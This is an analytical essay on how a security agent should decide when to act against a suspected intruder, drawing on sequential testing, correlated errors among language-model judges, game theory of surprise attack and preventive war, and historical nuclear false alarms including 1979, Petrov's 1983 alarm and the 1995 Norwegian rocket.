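At one reading a minute, an agent that needed a lead of four would wipe a healthy server about every six days. Requiring a lead of eight would reduce that to about once in 115 years and add only five minutes of delay. But the 115-year figure depends on false readings being independent of each other. A misconfigured backup job might produce positive readings for as long as it ran and push the lead past eight within ten minutes. The agent would then wipe healthy servers about as often as someone misconfigured a backup.

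Real detectors can also be far slower than the theoretical limit. Itkin tested several on text from language models, measuring how quickly they detected that a model had started making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), the shortest possible average delay was about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector averaged 11.5 tokens when it caught the change, but it did so in only 24% of cases. Counting misses as long delays raised the detectors' averages to between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the gap arose because the detector's score captured little of the available evidence, so a defender would probably gain more from better signals than from a better stopping rule.

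Albert Shiryaev's version, from 1963, tracks the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough. It needs an estimate of how often changes occur. If an account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over before each reading, then after a long run of negative readings the probability that an intruder controls it is about 1 in 8,000. Four positive readings in a row would raise that probability to 1%, 9%, 48% and then 89%. Unlike Page's total, this probability can be compared directly with an action threshold.

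### Why the boundary moves as a deadline nears

Wald's boundaries stay fixed throughout the test, which makes sense only if the agent can keep looking indefinitely. If the agent will soon run out of chances to look or time to act, it has to settle for weaker evidence.

Working backwards from the last chance to act shows how much weaker the evidence can be. The figures below use the losses, signal and hazard from the running example.

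| Looks remaining | Wipe at once if the probability of hostility is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.286 |

Allowing more than two looks would raise the first figure only slightly, and never above 0.77. With no looks left, the standard falls to the ordinary action threshold, because waiting can no longer prevent a wrongful wipe. An agent that still required 0.73 at that point would leave the server alone at a probability of 0.6, with an expected loss of 60, compared with 16 for wiping it.

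The agent's deadline is the last moment at which its response would still work, which may be well before the attack. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst who knows how long each response takes to prepare either warns commanders now or waits for another signal. They assume that the US fleet at Pearl Harbor needed two days' notice. The model produces an alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though the estimated probability of an attack on Hawaii was then close to zero.

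The alert comes so early because the model counts a successful surprise attack as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose those values themselves because they lacked records, and they acknowledge that the date of the alert depends heavily on them. They also assume that a crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. Neither assumption suits an agent that may be about to wipe a harmless server. A fleet that goes to sea can also return to port, so the example supports a very low threshold for a reversible alert but is little help in setting the threshold for a strike.

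### Asking language models for a verdict

An agent could gather evidence by asking language models, one after another, whether the logs show an intruder, and stop when the answers are decisive. Li and colleagues work out how to do this when the models differ in accuracy, price and speed. When the agent must be very sure, it can do nearly as well with two models as with many. One should be especially good at confirming that there is an intruder and the other at confirming that there isn't, and the agent should consult the one suited to whichever answer currently looks more likely. When each answer is only slightly informative, the best plan with a fixed number of questions costs four times as much as one that can stop early.

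These results assume that, given the truth, each answer is independent of all earlier ones, even when the same model answers twice. Li and colleagues measured how accurately 18 models checked solutions to university mathematics problems, then used those accuracies to simulate independent answers, so their experiment can't show what happens when models make the same mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which derives error limits for evaluations that use imperfect model judges, also assumes independence given the true answers.

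Asking one model the same question repeatedly is especially risky. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop sampling a model's answers, but the rule is designed to find the model's most consistent answer, which may be wrong. If a model always mistook a certain backup job for an intruder, the rule would stop sampling early and return the wrong answer.

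Different models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made the correlation slightly worse.

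Some of that 9.1% may reflect sentences that people also disagree on, although the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. The panel's models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of automated judge, and the correlation persisted with each vendor's higher-tier models.

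Wald's test can fail to keep false actions at the target rate if the models' errors are correlated. Suppose every model the agent might query would misclassify the same 1% of harmless cases as threats. The chance of false action is then at least 1%, ten times the target, and a unanimous verdict can never have a likelihood ratio above 100, however many models agree. A ratio of 100 would still be enough to justify wiping the file server, but it would raise the probability of a threat that began at 1 in 100,000 to no more than 0.1%.

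The agent also has to measure each model's error rates on cases with known answers. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, shows that evaluators can save many tests by stopping once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, this removed between 57% and 97% of the planned tests and barely changed the scores. But a precise estimate may still be wrong for the case at hand. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on the records it reads, so figures from one agent's records may not hold for another's. It recommends auditing a random sample of real cases.

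Once a few models agree, the agent would usually learn more than it would from another model by checking a source that could be wrong for different reasons. The backup schedule is one such source, provided the intruder hasn't edited it.

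## Allowing for an adversary that reacts to being watched

The calculations so far have assumed that the adversary has a fixed hazard and a fixed chance of setting off the signal, whatever the defender does. A real adversary may attack sooner because it notices the watching, or stay quiet until the watching stops. It can also choose what the agent will see, as an intruder does by editing the backup schedule.

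In the running example, watching is worthwhile only while the hazard is below about 0.49. Suppose a hostile intruder attacks at once if it notices the agent watching, and otherwise its hazard stays at 0.1. Watching is then worthwhile only if the chance of being noticed is below about 43%. Above that, the agent should wipe the server immediately, even though its evidence of hostility is no stronger.

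### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

An adversary that doesn't want to fight may still attack because it expects an attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could end up at war this way. The paper, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), opens with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

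Schelling gives each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks, w for a successful surprise attack, −w for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best outcome for both as long as w is less than 1. There is also a probability P that the other side attacks when it has no good reason to, through accident, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. If the other side otherwise means to hold back, the average payoffs are

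holding back: (1 − P) − P × w

attacking: (1 − P) × w.

Holding back is better than attacking when P < 1 − w. If w is 0.5, P must be below 0.5. At P = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4. At P = 0.8, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking is worth 0.1.

Schelling found that if both sides know the risks and calculate correctly, their worries about each other's worries don't make a small initial risk grow. If P is below the limit for both, neither has reason to strike out of fear, and both know it, so only the original risk remains. If P is above the limit for either side, that side attacks, and the other foresees this and attacks too.

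The spiral returns when warning systems are imperfect. Each side can make its system miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms, and any false alarm might lead it to attack by mistake. A side that sees more danger will usually make its system more sensitive. This increases the danger to the other side, which then does the same. If each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half of any increase it sees in the other's, an initial increase ends up about 1.3 times as large, or more than five times as large if each responds with nine tenths.

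A side can gain by weakening its own ability to surprise the other. If a surprise attack by either side succeeds only with probability Q, the limit on P rises to 1 − Qw. When w and Q are both 0.5, the two sides can tolerate a 75% risk of an unprovoked attack instead of 50%. Schelling suggests that a richer side might pay for its enemy's alarm system.

The model only partly fits an intruder. Reassurance won't stop someone who broke in to encrypt the company's files. But an email thief who would rather stay hidden might encrypt the files before leaving if they expected the agent to wipe the server. The model better fits two armed states, or two automated systems that can each disable the other. Researchers also create this situation when they put language models into first-strike games.

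### Option games

Companies face a milder version of this problem when the first to invest gains a lasting advantage. In the standard theory of real options, greater uncertainty makes a lone investor wait longer. *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) adds to this theory a rival who can invest first.

The firm that invests second behaves like a lone investor, because its rival has already invested. The firm that invests first cannot wait for its own best moment, since its rival would invest just before then. Each firm therefore has a reason to move earlier than the other, until investing first is worth exactly as much as investing second.

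The table applies their formulas to one of their examples. In it, the first firm loses a quarter of its income when the second arrives, and the second earns half of what a sole investor would. The interest rate is 5%, and nobody expects the market to grow. Each figure is the income at which a firm invests, divided by the income that would justify investing if the choice were now or never.

| Volatility | Lone investor | First of two rivals |
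|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| Rising without limit | Rises without limit | Never above 4 |

Fear of the rival therefore removes most of the extra patience that uncertainty would otherwise justify. It can also make the first firm invest earlier as uncertainty rises, which reverses the usual effect. Mason and Weeds find this reversal only when the first firm benefits from the second's arrival, and the effect is small. A defender rarely benefits from an attack on itself, so the limit on patience matters more for defence than the reversal.

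If investing together is rewarding enough, both firms may wait and then invest at the same moment, which suits them both better than racing to preempt each other. But the race is always possible, and each firm has to trust the other not to start it.

*The Risk of War* (Gauthier, 2024) applies the method to two countries and a shared resource whose value drifts at random. One country may seize the resource, and the other may then go to war over it. Each country's best strategy is partly random. Both are inclined to preempt, yet war may be delayed indefinitely, so a motive to strike first is weak evidence that a strike is near.

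In *Energy Real Options as a Predictor of War*, Gauthier, Chevallier and colleagues (2025) tested related models on wars since 1925 and found that adding energy prices improved forecasts. That gives the approach some support, but energy prices could help predict wars for many reasons unrelated to the value of waiting.

### Watching a weapons programme

In prevention, the adversary mainly chooses whether to build up its strength, and the defender mainly chooses how long to allow the build-up. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme. The programme must pass through two stages, and the watcher only sometimes learns which one it has reached. If the two sides have no agreement to stop the programme, and the watcher would rather fight than face a nuclear-armed rival, the watcher waits until a bomb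 seems close and then attacks.

The watcher may attack because a report shows that the programme has reached the last stage, or because it has gone too long without a report. Suppose the programme has a 20% chance per period of entering the last stage and, once there, a 10% chance per period of producing a bomb. By Bas and Coe's formula, the probability that it is in the last stage is 18% after one period without a report, 59% after five and 80% after ten. A report that the programme is still in the first stage would return the estimate to zero. A watcher that attacked after five periods without a report would have a 41% chance of hitting a programme still in its first stage.

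In the running example, a quiet period made the agent less suspicious, because harmless parties never attack. Here silence makes the watcher more suspicious, because it already knows that its rival is building something and is unsure only how far the work has got. If the last stage is quick, suspicion can rise only so far. With the two chances swapped, the estimated probability that the rival has reached the last stage never rises above 44%, because a programme that had reached it would probably have produced a bomb already.

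Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask what happens when the watcher doesn't know whether its rival is arming at all. The target can arm secretly at a cost K, which would shift power worth G from the watcher to the target. The watcher detects arming with probability d and never has a false alarm. It can then strike, at a cost S, before the new weapons are ready. Three conditions are necessary for war:

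- The shift in power is worth more to the target than arming costs (G > K).
- The shift would hurt the watcher more than a strike would (G > S).
- Arming is worthwhile for the target even after allowing for detection, so (1 − d) × G > K.

When all three hold, neither side can be predictable. If the target always armed, the watcher would always strike, and the target would be wasting its money. If the target never armed, the watcher would never strike, and the target could safely start. In equilibrium, the target therefore arms with probability

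1 / (d + (1 − d) × G / S),

and after a quiet signal the watcher holds back with probability K / ((1 − d) × G). After a detection it always strikes.

Take a shift in power worth 40, an arming cost of 10 and a detection rate of 50%.

| Cost of a strike to the watcher | Chance that the target arms | Chance of a strike | Share of strikes that hit a target that isn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 67% | 25% |
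| 10 | 40% | 60% | 50% |

When the watcher loses less by striking, the target is less likely to arm, so there are slightly fewer strikes, but a larger share of them are mistakes. The overall chance of a mistaken strike rises from 17% to 30%. More effective strikes have the same result. In Debs and Monteiro's longer version of the game, a strike stops the target from arming for a number of periods, and the more periods it lasts, the less the watcher loses per period of safety.

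The watcher makes these mistakes when it strikes after seeing nothing. Its alarm is never wrong, but it knows that an arming target often goes undetected, so it sometimes strikes without an alarm. An agent with a fast, cheap way to wipe servers could end up in the same position. If intruders knew about it, some would stay away, and a larger share of the remaining wipes would destroy healthy servers.

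### Attackers who save their best weapon

An attacker with a secret way into a system may prefer to keep it for later. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when to use it. The paper defines persistence as the chance that the way in will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone, and stealth as the chance that it will still work if the attacker uses it now. The model assumes that the attacker knows what is at stake today and how often larger stakes come up.

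In the first example, a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. With a persistence of 90%, a stealth of 45% and next year's gains worth 90% of this year's, the attacker should strike on any roll of 3 or more. If the stakes instead double with each number on the die, from 1 to 32, it should wait for a 5 or a 6. High persistence and rare but very large stakes both favour waiting, while high stealth favours striking sooner, because the attacker will probably be able to strike again.

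A long quiet period at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable the defender is. If an attacker would strike only during the week of a company merger, fifty ordinary weeks without an attack are equally likely whether or not the attacker is inside the network. The agent should count quiet as evidence only when an attacker would have had good reason to act.

The defender doesn't react in this model, but its precautions affect the attacker's timing. Regular software updates make a hidden weakness less likely to last, which can push the attacker to use it sooner and for lower stakes. Axelrod and Iliev cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so its makers had reason to use it soon.

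Attackers don't always time their actions well, either. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early when it cut off exports of rare-earth minerals in 2010 during a dispute with Japan. The cut-off worked once, but it prompted other countries to develop their own supplies. A defender that assumes its adversary will wait for the best moment could be caught off guard by an early attack.

### When the adversary knows the alarm

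Suppose the intruder on the file server knows that 25 logins in ten seconds will trigger the alarm, and spreads its logins out. The signal is then positive in 30% of hostile cases instead of 90%. It is still positive in 10% of harmless cases, and the hazard is still 0.1.

| Source of loss | If the agent wipes only after a positive signal | If it wipes whatever the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile party attacks during the watch | 4 | 4 |
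| Hostile party gives a negative signal and attacks later | 25.2 | 0 |
| Agent wipes a harmless party's server | 2.4 | 24 |
| Total | 31.6 | 28 |

A negative signal now lowers the probability of hostility only to 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.54), or about 0.32. That is above the action threshold of 0.286, so a negative signal no longer justifies leaving the server alone. Watching leads to a loss of at least 28, compared with 24 for acting now. The agent should therefore act at once against a careful intruder, although with the same suspicion it should have watched a careless one, for a loss of 10.

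If d is the detection rate, watching and acting now cost the same when

4 + 36 × (1 − d) + 2.4 = 24,

which gives d = 1 − 17.6 / 36, or about 51%. Below 40%, the signal is useless, because the agent would wipe the server after either result. Between 40% and 51%, a negative signal would justify restraint, but it wouldn't save enough wrongful wipes to make up for the attacks that land during the watch.

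The agent usually won't know how careful its adversary is. If watching detects 90% of careless adversaries and 30% of careful ones, it remains worthwhile until nearly two thirds of adversaries are careful. Past cases may underestimate that share, since the adversaries the company caught were the careless ones. An agent trained only against adversaries that never adapt would have the same bias.

Hiding also slows an intruder down, because it has to spread out its logins. Suppose it slows down enough that the agent can take ten independent looks before the total chance of an attack reaches 0.1. The agent could then wipe the server if at least two of the ten were positive. It would wipe about 26% of harmless parties' servers and miss about 15% of hostile parties that hadn't yet attacked, for an average loss of about 15.7. Watching would again be better than acting now, even though each look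 would still detect only 30% of intruders. A low detection rate is most dangerous when the intruder can hide without slowing down.

### Israel in 1967 and 1973

In May 1967, after a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria, Egypt moved its army into Sinai. It then ordered out the UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves but waited about two weeks while the United States looked for a diplomatic solution. Israel's position worsened as it waited, because much of its workforce was in uniform and Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. On 5 June, Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

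With aircraft parked in the open, the side that struck first would gain a great deal. In Schelling's terms, w was close to 1, and at w = 0.9 a side should attack once it puts the risk of being attacked above 10%. Israel's leaders therefore didn't need to be sure that Egypt would attack. Whether it would have is still disputed. The historian Michael Oren describes an Egyptian air attack planned for late May, which President Nasser called off. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian build-up did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

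Before the war of October 1973, Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal. In the spring of 1973, Israel responded to Egyptian preparations by mobilising some of its forces at considerable expense, but no attack followed. When Egypt announced another exercise for the start of October, Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely. It also believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel.

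A deceiver can make an alarm useless by setting it off too often, as well as by not setting it off at all. If troops always gather before an attack but also gather in one of every 50 ordinary weeks, seeing them gather has a likelihood ratio of 50. If they gather in half of ordinary weeks, the ratio falls to 2. Israel needed evidence that a training exercise was unlikely to produce. It had some, because the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria on 4 October.

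Early on 6 October, a well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel that war would begin that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for an air strike on Syria. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused but approved a large mobilisation. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

By that morning, Meir had little doubt that an attack was coming. She refused the strike because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it fired first, and the United States did send arms the following week. The running example cannot capture this reasoning because it assigns zero loss to a strike on a hostile party. If such a strike would cause a large loss, a defender may be right to hold back even when it is certain that the other party is hostile.

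In 1973, Israel's delay in calling up its reserves did more harm than its delay in striking. It could have called them up days earlier and sent them home if nothing happened. Comparing the 1967 and 1973 wars therefore doesn't show whether striking is better than waiting, because Israel waited in both, and in 1967 its army was already mobilised while it waited.

### Probes that are costly to fake

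A defender facing a deceptive adversary can probe it instead of waiting for evidence. A harmless party should pass a good probe easily, while a hostile party should be able to pass only by giving up something it needs. The Soviet evacuation was informative for a similar reason, because few governments would disrupt hundreds of families' lives to make an exercise look real.

The agent could ask the company's backup operator to pause the backup job for a minute. The burst of logins should stop if the job is causing it, and will probably continue if an intruder is. To be mistaken for the job, an intruder would have to control the backup system already, or notice the pause and stop at the same moment.

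Suppose 80% of hostile parties fail this test, along with 5% of harmless ones because of technical faults. With a hazard of 0.1, the average loss from running the test and then following its result is

40 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) + 24 × 0.05 = 12.4.

This is far better than acting now, at 24, or relying on the signal the intruder has learned to avoid, at 28. But a probe can also warn the intruder, and it stops being worthwhile if it raises the hazard above about 0.46. The agent should therefore prefer probes that look like routine events. It should also vary them, because an intruder that has seen the backup pause once can prepare for the next time.

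### Does known patience invite attack?

An adversary may learn that a defender tends to wait. This removes the reason to hurry for an adversary that would attack out of fear of being struck first, but it gives an opportunity to one that is looking for a chance to attack.

Sandroni and Urgun (2016), in *Dynamics in Art of War*, study two sides that see their odds of winning change at random each period. Either can start the fight at any time. In one version, the odds are equally likely to take any value. If a defeat hurts twice as much as a victory helps, a side that ignored the future would attack when its chance of winning was at least 67%. If next period's outcomes instead count for 90% of this period's, then by their formula the side should attack at 54% against an opponent that attacks once its own chance reaches 70%, but wait for 72% against one that waits for 95%.

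Waiting is safer when the opponent is patient, but an aggressive opponent is a reason to be more aggressive too. A more patient side waits longer if its odds are always good, but attacks sooner if they are always poor, because it fears what the opponent will do with a better opportunity. So a weak adversary may strike early because it cares about the future. The model assumes that a fight will come eventually, which makes early attacks look better than they would if lasting peace were possible.

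Models of arming differ on whether better monitoring helps. In the earlier example from Debs and Monteiro, raising the detection rate from 50% to 75% would end both the arming and the strikes, because the target could no longer expect to gain from arming. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring may instead encourage a weapons programme. One plausible reason is that a watcher confident of seeing the last stage in time has less need to act against the earlier stages.

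Patience is also hard to prove to an opponent. Schelling points out that a warning system's sensitivity depends partly on "how long one will wait to be 'sure'", which the opponent can't inspect. Promises of restraint are therefore less convincing than visible arrangements, such as forces badly suited to launching a surprise attack.

The worst policy the agent could publish is a fixed waiting time. An intruder who knew that the agent always watched for exactly one period could attack within that period. If every hostile party did this, watching would cost 42.4 instead of 10. The company can still announce what its agent will treat as proof of an intrusion, so that employees know what to avoid, while keeping the length of the watch secret and varying it.

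## Setting the trigger in advance in nuclear warning systems

A missile launched from a silo in Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take only ten minutes. That is too little time to debate from scratch how much evidence would justify firing back, so nuclear states fix most of their stopping rule in peacetime. This includes which sensors must agree, who must join the discussion, and the latest moment an order to launch would still work.

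### Three postures

A state can plan to launch on warning, to launch under attack, or to ride out an attack before deciding whether to retaliate. In a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) separates the first two by the evidence they require. Under launch on warning, the president could fire some land-based missiles once one kind of sensor had reported an attack and the crew at the sensor site had confirmed it. Launch under attack requires detection by two kinds of sensor and a predicted impact point in friendly territory. Satellites usually detect the heat of a rocket motor within about two minutes, but a radar may need another three to seven minutes to detect the missile.

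A state that rides out the attack waits for the explosions before deciding how to respond, and then has as long as its surviving leaders and communications allow.

Writers use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" inconsistently. Marsh notes that the analyst John Steinbruner treated them as the same thing. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of MIT argue that the US posture is really launch on warning, because no sensor can tell whether an incoming warhead is armed. The similar Soviet phrase meant launching after the first detonations, while the attack was still under way. "Launch under attack" can therefore mean firing before or after the first explosion, depending on whose posture it describes.

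In *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate how many minutes each posture leaves for a decision. The table gives their best guesses, with pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets.

| Country warned and type of attack | Launch on warning | Launch under attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) |
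| United States, submarine missiles | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) | 0 (0 to 2.5) |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 16 (9 to 23) | 11 (2 to 20) |
| Russia, submarine missiles | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

Waiting for the second kind of sensor takes about five minutes. A president would have time to wait if the missiles came from Russian silos, but waiting would use up all the available time if they came from a nearby submarine. The extra evidence is therefore hardest to get in the fastest attack, when a president would have the least time to consider a possible mistake.

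### From the first report to the president

In the system Marsh describes, four US command posts received missile warnings. The most important was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which judged whether a warning was real. The decision then passed through up to three conference calls.

The duty officer at any of the four posts could call a missile display conference. The officers compared what they saw, and NORAD phoned the sensor site to check that its screens showed the same thing. If the threat still looked real, NORAD called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could prepare bombers for take-off while NORAD's commander decided whether to report high or low confidence. The last stage, a missile attack conference, brought in the president.

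Marsh obtained the numbers of conferences from the Air Force.

| Year | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Only 6 of these 999 possible threats reached the second stage. None reached the third, and Barrett and colleagues knew of no US missile attack conference up to 2013.

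The number of false alarms depends on which conferences are counted. Some researchers treated every display conference as a false alarm and concluded that the danger was growing quickly. Marsh counts only threat assessment conferences and finds no false alarms after 1980. Marsh attributes the rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

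In a crisis, weaker evidence could be enough. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could have met the standard. NORAD was also prepared to treat a sensor's unexplained failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

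It makes sense to loosen the trigger somewhat in a crisis, because an attack is more likely then. But in the earlier example of two independent sensors, each alarm multiplied the odds of an attack by 990. A crisis could replace one of those alarms as evidence only if it made the odds of an attack about 990 times as high as in peacetime.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Documents released later appear to account for all four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. The first began after a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, as Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to the national security adviser. The radar had in fact detected an object in space, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. Its *Colonel Odom's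 “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had left a training tape in the system. Montoya and Kemp put the imaginary attack at 250 missiles and then 2,200, while the National Security Archive puts it at 1,400. The warning also appeared at the other three command posts. Bomber crews went to their planes and at least ten fighters took off, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

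According to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), officials told the press at the time that they had been sceptical of the alert and hadn't thought it urgent enough to notify top leaders. But according to the National Security Archive's later account, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That account probably deserves more weight on what NORAD believed, because officials had an obvious reason to play the incident down. Neither account suggests that anyone came close to ordering a launch.

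The third conference, in March 1980, followed real Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) explained in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

On 3 June 1980, a failed computer chip made NORAD's screens show 200 incoming missiles instead of 000. When the fault returned three days later, officers resolved it without a threat assessment conference, though some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter he considered the situation "very serious". In a memo that Time later described, Brown also assured Carter there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

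The tape and the chip introduced errors downstream of the satellites and radars, so adding more sensors to the same computers would not have helped. Calling the sensor sites did help, because the screens there showed no attack.

### Marsh's comparison of the postures

Marsh used the six threat assessment conferences to estimate how often each posture might lead to an accidental nuclear war. The conferences amount to about one false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, a single false alarm could start a war, so the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year.

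Launch under attack would need two false alarms, on different kinds of sensor, that overlapped for at least the three minutes needed to carry out a launch. Since a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate λ, the chance that the next one comes within k minutes is

1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk.

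With one alarm a year, or one every 525,600 minutes, this is 27 / 525,600, or about 0.000051. The average wait is about 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the average wait is 58,400 years. Marsh treats these as minimum waits because the calculation includes pairs of alarms from the same kind of sensor.

The one-year figure is far too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes that the president would fire on every low-confidence alarm. Even Marsh's version of launch on warning requires the sensor site to confirm the threat, and the sites did not confirm the alarms caused by the tape or the chip.

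The 19,467-year figure is probably too optimistic, since it assumes the false alarms are independent. If 1 alarm in 100 had a cause that triggered both kinds of sensor, the wait would fall to about 100 years. At 1 in 1,000, it would be about 950. Marsh writes that the sensor sites detected no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, but the October 1979 alarm came from a radar, and the March 1980 conference followed real launches. Both satellites and radars can detect a real rocket on an alarming course. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett lists the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries and the use of converted nuclear missiles to carry conventional warheads as possible sources of such alarms.

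Marsh's model therefore gives a good reason to require a second kind of sensor, but it does not reliably estimate how much safer that requirement makes the posture.

### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launched from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But they couldn't see any launch in the satellite's images, and Petrov reported a false alarm. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. In the popular account, Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war.

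Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, accepts that Petrov made the right call but finds that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely". The first alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on this one. Even if it had been, it would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made a launch order possible but did not give one. The launch order would normally have come only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

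The popular account depends heavily on Petrov's recollections, including a 2006 interview with the journalist David Hoffman, and on how tense relations were that autumn. Petrov could describe what happened in his command centre, but his account doesn't establish what the generals above him would have done if he had reported a real attack. Podvig draws on interviews, memoirs, semi-official histories and a specialist's book on Soviet command procedures. These sources describe how the system was supposed to work, but Podvig acknowledges that there are almost no documents about such incidents. The lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting therefore supports Podvig's view only modestly. The rule about waiting for explosions supports it more strongly, because the rule would also have protected against a mistake by Petrov.

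Petrov's reasoning was close to Bayes' rule. He thought a surprise attack unlikely to begin with, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before.

Other Soviet incidents had more mundane causes. In January 1978, a radar commander ran the system on training data to show a visiting party official how it worked, without telling headquarters. The system reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent a combat alert order to about 30 missile command centres, and only one obeyed.

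### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 km, and a Russian radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from that site.

President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to talk to military leaders during the incident. His statement became the basis for accounts in which Russia came within minutes of a launch. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase then, because no disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials merely demonstrated it to him the day after the incident. An early Russian news report that missile defences had shot the rocket down was certainly unreliable,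 since Russia had none in the region and the news agency withdrew the report within about an hour.

Even in Yeltsin's version, the suitcase was mainly a means of communication, and no account suggests that anyone issued the preliminary command. The incident is better evidence that a message was not passed on, a failure Norway addressed by changing its notification procedures.

### Does prompt launch deter an attack?

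Supporters of prompt launch argue that silos are easy to target because they can't move, but that an enemy has less to gain from attacking them if it expects the missiles to leave before its own warheads arrive. Barrett reports that some Russian analysts make this argument for Russia's forces, and that similar reasoning led both superpowers to consider launch on warning during the Cold War. In the United States, the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* describes silo-based missiles as valuable because they can respond more promptly than the rest of the force.

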